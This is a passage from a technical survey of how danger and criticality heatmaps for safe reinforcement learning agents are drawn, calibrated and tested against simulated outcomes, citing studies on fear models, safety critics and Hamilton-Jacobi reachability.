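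In *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*, Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023) object that avoiding rainbow colormaps has become dogma. They suggest placing particular hues at key values to make a "color ruler". On a danger heatmap, a change of hue could mark the danger threshold.

Most cells on a danger heatmap are safe, so most values fall in a small part of the scale. In tests by Duan and colleagues, this kind of skew changed the ranking of colour maps. The spectral map came second for telling values apart when the scoring ignored the data, but did much worse on skewed data. These scores are computed, but they broadly agree with earlier experiments on people.

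Some methods stretch the colours to fit the data. Crameri and colleagues advise against altering a well-designed colour map because this distorts the data, as uneven spacing on an axis would. One such method, histogram equalisation, is especially unsuitable for danger maps because it gives every colour about the same area. The darkest tenth of the scale therefore always covers about a tenth of the map, however safe the agent is.

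### From a score to a danger region

Cells with a risk score above the threshold form the danger region, and a contour line marks its edge. The right threshold is rarely obvious from the scores, because a critic's output of 0.3 may be inaccurate or may be an estimate of a discounted probability. Researchers may also be tempted to adjust the threshold until the region has the shape they expect.

A better basis for the threshold is held-out outcomes, which are the results of runs from known starting states that were not used in training. The critic may have overfitted the outcomes of its training runs, and a threshold based on those would then look better than it is. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 held-out states, of which 100 led to failure.

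| Threshold | States marked dangerous | Failures among them | States marked safe | False-safe states | Share of safe-marked states that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 60 | 930 | 40 | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 130 | 85 | 870 | 15 | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 348 | 98 | 652 | 2 | 0.3% |

If we allow at most 2% of the states marked safe to lead to failure, 0.3 is the highest of these thresholds that qualifies. Lowering it to 0.1 removes 13 false-safe states but marks 205 more harmless states as dangerous. The choice depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm. The threshold also has to be chosen again for each new critic, because a different discount or training run can change what a score of 0.3 means.

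Criticality scores need a similar conversion. Grushin and colleagues group states by score and plot the mean, median and 95th percentile of the measured loss from random actions in each group. Someone who can tolerate a loss of 28 could set the threshold at the score where the 95th percentile first exceeds 28. Before using the 95th percentile curve for heatmaps, Grushin and colleagues adjust it so that it never falls as the score rises. If the percentiles for four rising scores were 10, 30, 25 and 40, the third would become 30. Without this step, a tolerance of 28 would mark the third group as safe and the second, which has a lower score, as dangerous. The corrected curve gives a single threshold, but it no longer shows that the score ranked those two groups wrongly.

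Changing the threshold moves the boundary by roughly the change in threshold divided by the slope of the score there. If the learned risk falls by 0.1 per metre as the car moves away from the wall, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the boundary by 2 metres. If it falls by 1 per metre, the boundary moves by only 20 centimetres. In the maze, a shift of 0.15 units around each cliff is enough to close the gap between the two danger regions on the map.

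The discount factor γ also affects the slope. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their critic's risk rose more gradually towards obstacles when γ was higher. If an agent is certain to fail, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 moves the boundary from 6 to 11 steps before the failure with γ = 0.9, but from 68 to 119 steps with γ = 0.99. Drawing two or three contours shows how much the region depends on the threshold.

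### What a published heatmap should state

- The quantity, its units, its discount and the policy it describes
- The range of each axis, the grid spacing and the fixed value of every variable not shown
- Any interpolation between samples or averaging over cells
- Whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, its limits and the colour for zeros
- The lowest and highest values before clamping, and the share of cells beyond the limits
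- Any cells left out of the colour range, and their colour
- Whether panels shown together share one scale
- The name of the colour map and the value at its midpoint if it is diverging, next to a labelled colour bar
- The danger threshold, the rule for choosing it, the number of held-out outcomes behind it and the false-safe rate it gave

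## Checking how the training data shaped the heatmap

Coverage is how much training data lies near a given state. Where coverage is low, the heatmap's colour is extrapolated and depends mainly on how the network extends the pattern it fitted elsewhere.

Suppose the braking car never went faster than 10 m/s in training, and its critic learned the Hamilton–Jacobi safety value perfectly up to that speed. Many networks compute piecewise linear functions, so they extrapolate in a straight line once they are far enough outside their training data. At 10 m/s, each extra metre per second adds about 2 metres to the stopping distance. Extending the boundary at that slope puts it at 30 metres for a car at 20 m/s, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. The states between 30 and 40 metres are therefore false-safe, yet the boundary looks as sharp there as at lower speeds.

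### How avoiding a hazard removes it from the data

An untrained car crashes often, so its critic gets plenty of examples near the wall. It stops getting them once the car learns to brake in time. If the car always brakes fully from a point that leaves 3 metres to spare, it stays 3 metres outside the stopping curve as it slows, so further training adds no data at the curve.

Many agents draw random samples for their updates from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. A full buffer deletes its oldest entries to make room for new ones, so old crashes eventually stop affecting the updates. A buffer with room for 50,000 steps holds 1,250 runs of 40 steps each, so after 1,250 runs without a crash it contains no crashes. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, point out that sampling from all past experience does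 not solve the problem, because states the agent no longer visits make up an ever smaller share of that experience. A larger penalty for crashing doesn't help either once the crashes have left the buffer.

### Where the agent went and what it learned

Some heatmaps in this field show only where the agent has been. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a set of safety tasks built on the video game Doom and draws such maps by counting visits to each location over the latest 1,000 episodes. In one task, Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones, and the maps follow a single training method over 100 million steps. At first the agent wanders at random and keeps hitting the walls. It then covers the map with a risky strategy that earns high rewards at high cost, and later limits its movements to reduce the cost. By the end it earns high rewards within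 the cost limit.

The maps make the overcautious phase easy to spot, but they do not show what the agent learned about the places it avoided. A location may have few visits because it is behind a wall, has nothing worth collecting or has a high predicted cost, and one has to query a critic there to find out which. A critic's heatmap does not show which cells the agent has visited, so it makes sense to print the two maps side by side.

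### Showing coverage on the danger map

The danger map can also show coverage, either as contour lines of visit density or as colours that fade to grey where data are scarce. A simpler option is to blank out every cell below a minimum visit count. *Certified Safety Curation* sets this minimum at 25. If the agent survived all 25 visits to a state, the true failure probability could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level, assuming independent visits. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 visits without a failure.

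A careful agent rarely enters the danger region, so masking rarely visited states tends to hide the region the reader wants to see. Fading the colours in those states is usually better, because the reader can still see the critic's estimates and tell that little data supports them.

The count also has to match what the map shows. If the map shows the car's yard at 20 m/s, hundreds of visits to a position at walking pace are not evidence about that position at 20 m/s. The plotter should therefore measure the distance to the nearest training states across all the variables, with the variables on comparable scales. Criticality maps need a separate count for each action, because an agent can cross the gap in the cliff maze thousands of times by moving right without ever learning what happens if it moves up. If the critic trains from a replay buffer, the steps still in the buffer matter more than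 the total number of visits since training began.

Even a perfect count measures only the amount of data. A critic can be wrong in a well-covered area, for example because of a heavy discount, and its extrapolation can happen to be right in an area with no data.

### Comparing seeds and critics

Retraining the agent from several random seeds shows which features of a heatmap recur. A new seed changes the network's starting weights and the agent's random moves, and therefore the training data. To show a danger region, one can plot the share of runs in which each cell is dangerous. This is clearer than averaging the risk maps, which blurs a boundary that is sharp in every map but shifts slightly between them.

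You can easily miss a problem if you check only a few seeds. If one training run in five produces a map with a hole in the danger region, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will produce one. The runs also use the same reward, discount and network design, so errors from those sources appear on every map. If the agents all learn to avoid the same hazard, they will all stop collecting data there too.

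An ensemble of several critics, trained on the same data from different starting weights, takes less computation. The plotter maps the standard deviation of their outputs. Suppose five critics estimate the failure risk of one cell at 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. All five are close to an even chance of failure, as there might be on an icy bend. In another cell, the estimates are 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. Both cells average 0.5, so a heatmap of the average would give them the same colour. But the standard deviation is 0.01 in the first cell and 0.4 in the second, because the critics' estimates for the second have not converged.

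Agreement between critics is only weak evidence that a cell is right, though disagreement is a good reason to distrust it. Networks of the same design can extrapolate in the same way, so five critics might all put the boundary for a car travelling at 20 m/s near 30 metres. Training each critic on a different random part of the data makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, compute an uncertainty score from a single critic. For each state and action, they take the derivatives g of the critic's output with respect to all of its adjustable numbers. The score is

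u = g·(G + δI)⁻¹·gᵀ,

where G adds up the products gᵢᵀgᵢ over a batch of training samples, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. It is high where the output depends on combinations of weights that the batch barely constrains. The simplest possible critic has one adjustable number w and returns w·x, so its g is just x. With 100 samples at x = 1 and δ = 1, the score is 0.01 at x = 1 and 0.99 at x = 10, far outside the data. The observed costs do not appear in the formula, so the score can reveal thin data but not a wrong value where data are plentiful.

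### A heatmap that faded during training

The cliff-maze study by Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues shows how much a map can change while the agent's performance stays the same. They trained deep Q-networks (DQNs), which are Q-learning agents whose critic is a neural network. At each step, the agent makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise takes its highest-rated action. Five agents lowered ε along a fixed exponential curve, and another five used an adaptive schedule that lowers ε only when the average reward exceeds its previous best. In both groups, ε started at 0.9 and had a minimum of 0.01. Every agent trained for 2,000 episodes with a replay buffer of 50,000, and the researchers saved a copy of each network every 100 episodes.

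They then mapped the variance of Q across the four actions at episodes 200, 500, 1,200 and 1,900. The gap and its surroundings lit up and later faded under the exponential schedule, but stayed bright under the adaptive one. Neither rewards nor visits to the gap can explain this difference, because both were similar in the two groups. Rewards levelled off at around 1,200 episodes, and visits averaged about 5,700 under the exponential schedule and 6,000 under the adaptive one, or roughly three per episode.

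The fading looks like a real error. A move up or down in the gap ends the run with −1 whatever the agent does elsewhere, so the true values of those two moves never change. As the agent gets better at reaching the goal, the values of the other two moves rise, and the true variance rises with them. However, each series shows only one of the five agents, so it is unclear for how many of the others the gap faded. The heatmaps are also normalised, so a new peak elsewhere may have made the gap look fainter. The paper links to its code but does not explain the normalisation.

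### Did the variety of actions make the difference?

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that the agents need diverse experience in critical states, but their counts of the actions chosen in the gap fit this poorly. The agents whose maps faded spread their choices more evenly over the four moves and kept choosing up and down until about episode 750. The agents whose maps stayed bright strongly preferred left and right. The group that lost its criticality therefore had more diverse experience, in the ordinary sense of "diverse", including more of the fatal moves.

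The paper therefore uses the term "targeted diversity" for actions that keep the agent in the gap for longer, and it notes that the adaptive agents had longer episodes. But moving left and right gives a critic no direct evidence about the value of moving up or down. The adaptive agents also did not make more random moves in the maze, where their ε fell faster than the other group's.

The timing of the falls could also explain this. Once the exponential agents stopped choosing fatal moves, their critics had few falls left to learn from. Half of the random moves in the gap are fatal, so with ε at its minimum of 0.01, an agent that takes three steps there per episode falls because of a random move about once in 67 episodes. A buffer of 50,000 steps with 40 steps per episode would then hold about 19 such falls. If each update uses 32 steps from the buffer, only about 1.2% of updates include one.

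This explains the fading but not why the other group kept its criticality with even fewer fatal moves. The values of up and down may have started low in those networks and hardly any update changed them, in which case the bright gap would be partly due to luck. One could test this by recording the values of all four actions in the gap and the number of falls in the buffer at every checkpoint. Retraining the exponential agents with a guaranteed share of falls in every update would show whether missing data caused the fading.

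### The highway experiment

The same researchers repeated the comparison in a highway simulator with five actions: change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. They again trained five agents per schedule, this time for 50,000 steps. They measured the variance of Q in four hand-made traffic situations instead of mapping the state space. In one, the car has to pass between the vehicles ahead without slowing down, because others are close behind.

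Under the exponential schedule, average criticality rose for about 1,000 episodes and then declined in all four situations. Under the adaptive schedule, it increased in three situations, though the agents differed widely in one of them. In the fourth, where the car can either overtake on the right or pass slowly between the vehicles ahead, criticality faded after about episode 1,500. The final rewards of the two groups were again similar.

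These results are harder to interpret than those from the maze. A bad lane change may not end in a crash if the driver can correct it, so the true criticality of a traffic situation can fall as the agent improves. Some of the decline might therefore be correct, but there is no reference value for each situation to check it against. The highway curves do have the advantage of covering all five agents per group, unlike the maze heatmaps.

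### Fading without a change in behaviour

An agent that takes its highest-rated action can behave as before even after losing most of its criticality. The table shows invented values for the gap at three stages of training.

| Stage | Q(right) | Q(left) | Q(up) | Q(down) | Variance | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger learned | 8.43 | 8.26 | −1 | −1 | 21.8 | Right |
| Danger faded | 8.43 | 8.26 | 6 | 6 | 1.4 | Right |
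| Drift past the best action | 8.43 | 8.26 | 8.5 | 6 | 1.1 | Up, onto the cliff |

Upward drift is plausible because moving up is harmless almost everywhere else in the maze, and its value there is close to the best move's. A network no longer trained on falls can generalise that pattern to the gap. Between the first and second stages, the variance drops by more than 90%, but the agent still moves right and earns the same reward, so a reward curve would not show the change. At the third stage the agent walks onto the cliff, although the variance has barely changed since the second.

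Missing data can also raise the variance. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that a high variance of Q may reflect the network's uncertainty instead of criticality. Independent errors in the action values with a standard deviation of 2 would add 3 to the variance on average, more than the whole variance of the faded gap. Averaging each action's value over an ensemble of five critics before computing the variance would reduce the added amount to 0.6, provided the critics' errors are independent.

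### Agents that forget catastrophes

After a fall like the one at the third stage, the critic has a fresh example and can learn the danger again. Lipton and colleagues argue that this cycle of forgetting and relearning makes DQN agents repeat their worst mistakes for as long as they keep learning. They built a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate it. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so the player collects more by staying high up, but going past either end means falling off, which ends the run.

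A good policy only needs to move right below a threshold and left above it. The DQN agent soon learned to avoid falling, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right and fell off again. In Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the agent settled into a constant rate of catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues measured failures but did not map criticality, so the idea that a fading heatmap is an early sign of such a relapse remains a guess. In the maze study, the rewards showed no sign of a relapse within 2,000 episodes.

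Their remedy is a fear model, a separate network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, which they call the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the states within the fear radius before it go into a danger buffer. Earlier states from that run go into a safe buffer, along with states from runs without a catastrophe. Every update of the fear model draws half its training examples from each buffer, so half are danger states even if the agent has not failed for a long time. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer never has to discard any states. The method then lowers the agent's Q-learning target in proportion to the predicted danger of the next state.

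In Adventure Seeker, all agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing the ordinary DQN its past catastrophes more often did not help, which suggests that retaining the failures is not enough and that the states leading up to them need their own label. The benefit was less clear in the video game Seaquest, where agents with a fear model earned more reward but lost lives about as often.

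### Reading a heatmap of the fear model

A fear model can give a heatmap that fades less, but the heatmap depends on the fear radius. Take a car that hits the wall at 10 m/s without braking, in steps of 0.1 seconds. With a radius of 5 steps, only its last 5 metres count as dangerous, although the crash was unavoidable from 10 metres. With a radius of 20 steps, the danger region reaches back 20 metres and includes states from which a better driver could have stopped. Lipton and colleagues found that their radius was too short in Cart-Pole. On the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole, so they switched to a radius of 20.

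Training on an equal mix of safe and dangerous examples also inflates the output. Suppose the buffers contain 1,000 dangerous states and 99,000 safe ones, and 10 of 100 visits to one spot on the map led to a catastrophe. That spot accounts for 1% of the danger buffer but only 0.09% of the safe buffer, so a perfectly trained fear model returns 0.92 there instead of 0.10. The ranking of the states is still right, but the plotter should not label the colour bar as a probability without correcting for the mix.

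The danger buffer also preserves the mistakes of earlier policies. A state in which the untrained agent always crashed stays in the buffer after the agent learns to handle it, and later safe visits only partly offset the old label. Such labels also affect a map of the agent's Q-values, because these now include the fear penalty. In Adventure Seeker, the penalty for a state with a predicted danger of 1 is 40 points, whereas the highest possible reward per step is 1.

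### Danger that the agent exaggerates

Early failures can also make a map too red. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* shows this in Island Navigation, a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without entering water, which brings a penalty and ends the run. The researchers trained DQN agents on four layouts, and some of the agents also received each cell's distance to the nearest water. Those agents learned low values for cells beside the water and high values for cells three steps away, and they found a good route. The agents without this information learned low values everywhere and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until they reached the 100-step limit.

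The paper attributes the low values to overestimated risk, which it links to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experiences. The values alone cannot establish this, because only the goal gives positive reward, and an agent that seldom reaches it would probably give every cell a low value. If a safety critic also rated cells far from the water as risky, that would show that the agent overestimates the danger.

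If the critic forgets or underestimates a hazard, the agent will sooner or later enter it and fail, which gives the critic new data to correct the estimate. Overestimates can last longer because the agent avoids the area and so never collects data showing that it is safe. A large red area on the heatmap with almost no recent visits could therefore be either a real hazard or the result of a few early accidents.

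The same paper compared two versions of its model of steps to failure, one trained only on runs of the current policy and the other on past experience from many policies. Agents using the second version performed better, which the paper attributes partly to the past experience covering more of the state space.

An agent can also learn to fear places it has never visited. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) give their agent a few example sequences of dangerous behaviour and penalise it for similar behaviour. Changing the threshold for this fear response produced a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders. The coverage shown on a map of such a penalty should include the examples, because the fear is learned from them and a count of the agent's own visits would omit them.

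*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a safety critic trained to overestimate the probability of failure so that the agent explores more carefully. Training fits the critic to observed failures, but also raises its estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the replay buffer. A high value can therefore mean that the agent has hardly tried the action, so a caption should mention this kind of training.

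Bethell and colleagues compared the cost maps of several critics with the true costs in a simulated task in which a car has to reach a goal among hazards. They measured how well the maps reproduced the hazard boundaries by the error in the slope of the predicted cost. This error was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic, 1.95 for a conservative one and 0.10 for their own, which is conservative mainly where its cost predictions are both uncertain and high. The conservative critic nevertheless had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, so a map can evidently separate these areas well overall and still be inaccurate at the boundary.

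However, their method complicates the coverage checks. After each update, it picks the states and actions with the highest uncertainty scores and trains the critic on invented costs there, interpolated from neighbours with low uncertainty. This lowers the uncertainty in thinly covered areas without adding any new outcomes. A smooth colour and a low uncertainty score in such an area may therefore reflect only the values around it, so the plotter should count real and invented examples separately.

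## Testing the heatmap against what happens in the environment

The most direct test of a danger heatmap is to put the agent in a state and see whether it fails. For a map of failure probability, the procedure is:

1. Draw states at random from the area the map covers, keeping any variable that isn't plotted at the value in the caption.
2. Set the simulator to each state and run the policy that the map describes, with the same amount of random exploration.
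3. Stop at the first failure or after a fixed number of steps, and record the outcome and the time.
4. Compare the outcomes with the critic's values for the same states.

The outcome recorded in each run must match the quantity on the heatmap. A map of failure within 20 steps needs runs of 20 steps. For a discounted failure probability, the tester discounts each failure by the number of steps before it. The critic should return the average of these outcomes.

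These runs test a map of danger under the agent's own policy. They are weaker evidence about a map of unavoidable danger, because a crash from a cell marked safe does not refute such a map. Survival is more informative, because a single run in which the braking car stops from 9 metres at 10 m/s would prove that the map wrongly marks that state as doomed.

### How many runs it takes

On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, 100 runs per cell add up to a million runs. If each run has 100 steps, this takes just under three hours on a simulator that computes 10,000 steps per second, but more than 11 days on one that computes 100.

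Even then, each cell's estimate is rough. If none of the 100 runs from a cell fails, the true failure probability could still be about 3%, because 100 runs from a state with that probability would all avoid failure 4.8% of the time. If every cell had a 3% failure probability, about 480 of the 10,000 would show no failures.

If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, one run per cell is enough. Otherwise, it helps to start with ten runs per cell and use the remaining runs on cells with mixed results, which tend to lie near the boundary.

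A much quicker test checks the safe area as a whole. The tester draws 300 random states from the cells marked safe and runs the agent once from each. If no run fails, the average failure rate over that area is probably below 1%. This is only weak evidence about any single cell. If the agent were certain to fail from 0.5% of the safe area, 300 random states would miss that part 22% of the time.

### When the simulator cannot return to a state

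Many simulators can save a state and reload it. If one can't, the tester can replay the recorded actions up to the state of interest and continue from there, provided the simulator is deterministic and can restart from the same initial state. Grushin and colleagues recommend this for their own measurements, though it is slower because every run repeats the beginning.

A physical robot offers neither option. The tester can then use recordings that the critic did not train on and label each state by whether a failure followed within k steps. Three details affect the result:

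- States from one run share an outcome, so 40 runs of 50 states are much weaker evidence than 2,000 separate tests. The tester should calculate the uncertainty from the number of runs.
- If a run stops at a time limit, the outcomes of its last k states are unknown. Labelling them safe would hide failures that were about to happen.
- If a supervisor takes over just before a crash, the recording contains no crash. Takeovers need their own label.

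Recordings also leave out danger regions that the agent avoids. To test one, another driver can bring the car to a state inside it, say 12 metres from a foam wall at 10 m/s, and then hand over to the agent.

### Counting the errors

Once each sampled state has an outcome, one can count the false-safe states and false alarms. Accuracy, the share of cells the map classifies correctly, is a poor summary because most cells are safe. In this invented example, 500 of 10,000 cells are dangerous.

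| Map | Accuracy | Dangerous cells marked safe | Share of safe-marked cells that are dangerous | Safe cells marked dangerous | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, everything safe | 95% | 100% | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Moderate | 97% | 20% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.73 |
| Cautious | 89.8% | 2% | 0.1% | 10.6% | 0.49 |

The blank map is 95% accurate even though it misses every dangerous cell. The cautious map is less accurate but misses only 10. Either of the middle columns could be called the "false-safe rate", and for the moderate map they differ by a factor of almost 20, so anyone reporting this rate has to state which one they used.

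F1 combines precision, the share of cells marked dangerous that really are dangerous, with recall, the share of dangerous cells that the map marks. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Unlike accuracy, F1 doesn't count cells correctly marked safe. Extending the axes to include another 10,000 obviously safe cells would raise the moderate map's accuracy to 98.5% but leave its F1 at 0.73. However, F1 weighs a missed hazard the same as a false alarm, which is why the cautious map scores worse than the moderate one. For a danger map, the two error rates are more useful than F1 alone.

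All of these measures count cells, but an error that covers few cells can still matter a lot. Suppose a critic places the braking car's boundary 1 metre too close to the wall. On a map of speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 100 metres, only about 0.9% of the cells are false-safe. But a car that starts braking at the learned boundary hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. The tester should therefore also report the distance between the learned and true boundaries and take extra samples near them.

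### Ranking and calibration

The scores can also be tested directly, without using a threshold to split them into two classes. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the states by one quantity matches their order by another. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. It suits scores without a natural unit, such as reward values.

Rank correlation works badly with yes-or-no outcomes. If 5% of states fail and every failing state has a higher score than every surviving one, the correlation is still only about 0.38, because the outcomes are nearly all tied. A better measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing state scores higher than a randomly chosen surviving one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order.

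A map can rank every state correctly and still show the wrong probabilities, for example if every value is a tenth of the true risk. A calibration test checks for this by grouping states with similar predictions and comparing each group's average prediction with its observed failure rate. If 24 of 200 states with a predicted risk near 0.3 lead to failure, the observed rate is 0.12, so the map overestimates the risk for that group. A well-calibrated map can still fail to show where the danger is. For example, if 5% of the states lead to failure, a map that shows 0.05 everywhere is perfectly calibrated.

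### Comparing with a solved safe set

If the equations of motion are known and there are only a few state variables, the tester can overlay the learned boundary on one computed by a Hamilton–Jacobi solver and count the differences. This tests a map of unavoidable danger directly, without depending on how well an agent drives.

*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests learned safety values for a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The study trains one network to handle many arrangements of round obstacles and compares it with six other methods. Because the reference solver also has errors, the researchers checked it by refining the grid, running the car and using a second solver. They ignored disagreements smaller than 0.02 in the safety value.

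Their main score is recovery, the share of the truly safe set that a method marks as safe. One minus recovery is the false-alarm rate, so recovery doesn't measure how often a method marks unsafe states as safe. One method in the comparison solves each obstacle separately and takes the lowest of the safety values. A version of it had a recovery of 1.000 in all nine main settings, but in scenes with dead ends the car collided in 1.3% of runs that started from states marked safe. A car in a dead end may be able to steer around either of two obstacles but not both. Building a danger map by overlaying separate maps for each hazard will produce the same error.

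To compare the methods fairly, the researchers raised each one's safety threshold until test runs supported the same low failure rate, then measured recovery again. In the largest scenes, recovery fell from 0.995 to 0.194 for HJRNO but stayed at about 0.98 for the paper's own method. The two measurements used different numbers of scenes, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. HJRNO's first score was high largely because the method marked too much as safe.

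The study also gives a reason why learned safety values tend to err in this direction. The networks that learn these values are usually trained to make both sides of the safety equation equal. The researchers prove that, for this kind of problem, a function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still lie above the true value, because of kinks where its slope changes abruptly. They therefore penalise only the violations that could make an unsafe state look safe, and otherwise push the value up so that the safe area grows.

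Their network produced no false-safe states beyond the tolerance and no collisions in the nine main settings. In three settings that were more crowded, it had to merge neighbouring obstacles into larger ones. One of these settings had 784 false-safe grid points, all where a merged obstacle was larger than any in training. A coverage check would have flagged them all.

### When the two tests disagree

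The same study used a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, too many for a grid. In place of the solved set, the researchers tried 1,027 fixed sequences of controls from each state and counted the state as safe if any sequence avoided every obstacle for one second. One success proves that the state is safe for that second, but if all 1,027 fail, an untried sequence might still avoid the obstacles.

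In a large room, one comparison method, DeepReach, did almost perfectly on this test, with all but 0.7% of the states it marked as safe falling in the reference set. Yet when the quadrotor followed the controls recommended by DeepReach's safety value, it collided from 13% of the states marked as safe. A collision was avoidable from nearly all of these states, but the recommended controls did not always avoid it. Anyone who plans to use those controls therefore needs to know the collision rate.

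The result also depends on where the runs start. In rooms with few obstacles, another method collided in 0.11% of all runs but in 1.34% of those that started within half a metre of an obstacle.

### Measuring true criticality

A criticality map needs a different test, because a run under the agent's normal policy doesn't show what a mistake would have cost. Grushin and colleagues define true criticality as the expected drop in discounted reward when random actions replace the agent's own for n steps:

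c(t,n) = E[R | agent's policy] − E[R | n random actions from step t, then the agent's policy].

R is the discounted reward from step t onward. The random actions are drawn uniformly from all available actions, so some are the ones the agent would have picked.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the agent to step t and save the state.
2. Continue with the normal policy for h steps and add up the discounted rewards.
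3. Reload the state, take n random actions, let the policy finish the h steps, and add up the rewards again. Repeat this many times with new random actions.
4. Subtract the average from step 3 from the total in step 2.

The researchers choose h so that the ignored rewards matter little. With γ = 0.99, rewards after 459 steps carry less than 1% of the weight they would have at the start. They repeat step 3 at least ten times and continue until the 95% margin of error is at most 0.2 units of reward. That takes about 24 repetitions if the drop in reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 385 if the standard deviation is 2.

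In a random environment, the normal run in step 2 also needs repeating. The method does not work in a random environment whose states cannot be saved.

In the gap of the cliff maze, true criticality is about 4.8 for one random action, 7.1 for two and 8.3 for three, if the gap is long enough for the agent to stay inside. The value for one action equals the best action value minus the average action value, so it can be calculated from a correct critic. Longer random sequences matter when steps are short. With steps of 0.05 units, an agent moving at random from the middle of the gap reaches a cliff after about 18 moves on average, so a map of c for n = 32 would show the gap clearly, but a map for n = 1 would not.

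The method takes a lot of computation. Grushin and colleagues needed about a week on one eight-core machine with a graphics card to collect data for two agents in each of two video games. A heatmap with 10,000 cells would take at least 46 million simulator steps for a single value of n, even with the minimum of ten repetitions. It is more practical to measure true criticality in a few hundred cells and check whether the critic's scores rank them correctly.

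The choice of cells matters because high scores are rare. The researchers picked a random time step for half of their 1,000 episodes, and for the other half they picked steps that spread the scores evenly. Testing only high-scoring states, as earlier evaluations did, misses any state that the critic wrongly rates as harmless.

### Safety margins and the 47% result

A safety margin expresses criticality as the largest number of random actions the agent can take without the expected loss exceeding a tolerance the user chooses. In the cliff-maze gap, the margin is 1 for a tolerance of 5, because the expected loss is 4.8 after one random action and 7.1 after two.

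Computing this while an agent is running would be too slow, so Grushin and colleagues look it up in tables built from the 95th percentile curves described earlier, using a proxy score that is quick to compute. On 200 episodes not used to build the tables, losses exceeded that percentile in at most 7% of cases, against an intended 5%. The researchers draw the tables as heatmaps whose axes are the proxy score and the tolerance, so a dark patch does not mark a region of the state space.

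The definition also requires every smaller number of mistakes to be tolerable. This matters for one of the Pong agents, because 16 random actions sometimes did more damage than 32. The 16 actions disrupted the agent's play enough that it lost a second point after they had stopped.

Grushin and colleagues' best-known result comes from Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. For an agent trained with A3C, 47% of losses fell within the lowest 5% of safety margins, over nine times what chance would give. The researchers suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half the losses. For a second agent, trained with APE-X, 22% of losses fell within the lowest 5% of margins.

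Both figures describe the proxy score one step before the ship is lost, which leaves a supervisor very little time. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the same work, also reports that earlier warnings were weaker. With a tolerance of 1, the A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 random actions over whole episodes and 3.4 at four steps before a loss. The APE-X agent's margin averaged 4.7 and 4.5, so there was hardly any warning at that point. Nobody took over from the agent in the experiment, so it did not measure how many losses a supervisor would prevent.

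True criticality is low when the agent's own action is the mistake, as is often the case just before a loss. The proxy score still tends to be high in these states, because similar situations are critical when the agent plays well. Grading a heatmap by true criticality would therefore count these cells as errors, although they are among the most useful warnings on the map.

### Is distance to a hazard the right yardstick?

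Many heatmaps have not been tested this way, but a few from 2026 have been, with numerical results. *Certified Safety Curation* compares its learned value with the distance to the nearest hazard in three layouts of a navigation task. The network learned from comparisons of short clips and never received the hazards' positions. As expected, values tended to be higher further from hazards, with rank correlations of 0.43, 0.44 and 0.20.

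Distance is a poor standard for a moving agent, so a weak correlation with it doesn't necessarily mean the map is poor. Suppose the braking car's distance d and speed v are independent and uniformly distributed, with d between 0 and 20 metres and v between 0 and 20 m/s. The correct safety value, d − v²/(2b) with b = 5 m/s², then has a rank correlation of only about 0.45 with distance, so even a perfect map would score no better than the first two layouts.

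A low correlation with distance can therefore mean that the critic is wrong or that its values also depend on speed. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by setting the velocity to zero in the same states. The correlations fell to 0.09, 0.27 and 0.15, although they should have risen if speed had merely obscured the effect of distance. The researchers conclude that the value reflects proximity and motion together. Another possibility is that motionless states were rare in the training data and the network was extrapolating.

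The correlations changed to 0.17, 0.29 and 0.22 when the researchers used cell averages instead of individual states. This method gives each cell equal weight, however often the agent visited it. The printed heatmap shows cells, so the lower numbers describe it better in the first two layouts.

The same study also compared the learned value with the time until the next violation, which is a more relevant measure. Across nine tasks, the value fell by two to four standard deviations between states long before a violation and states just before one, although in places it rose by up to 0.9 standard deviations as a violation approached. This is better evidence that the value tracks danger than any of the correlations with distance, but it covers only states that the recorded runs visited.

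### F1 over the course of training

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) plots a heatmap beside an F1 curve. The agent is a simulated four-legged robot in a C-shaped maze, where every step too close to a wall has a cost of 1. A network called the cost model learns which positions have a cost, and one part of the agent uses it to choose safe intermediate goals.

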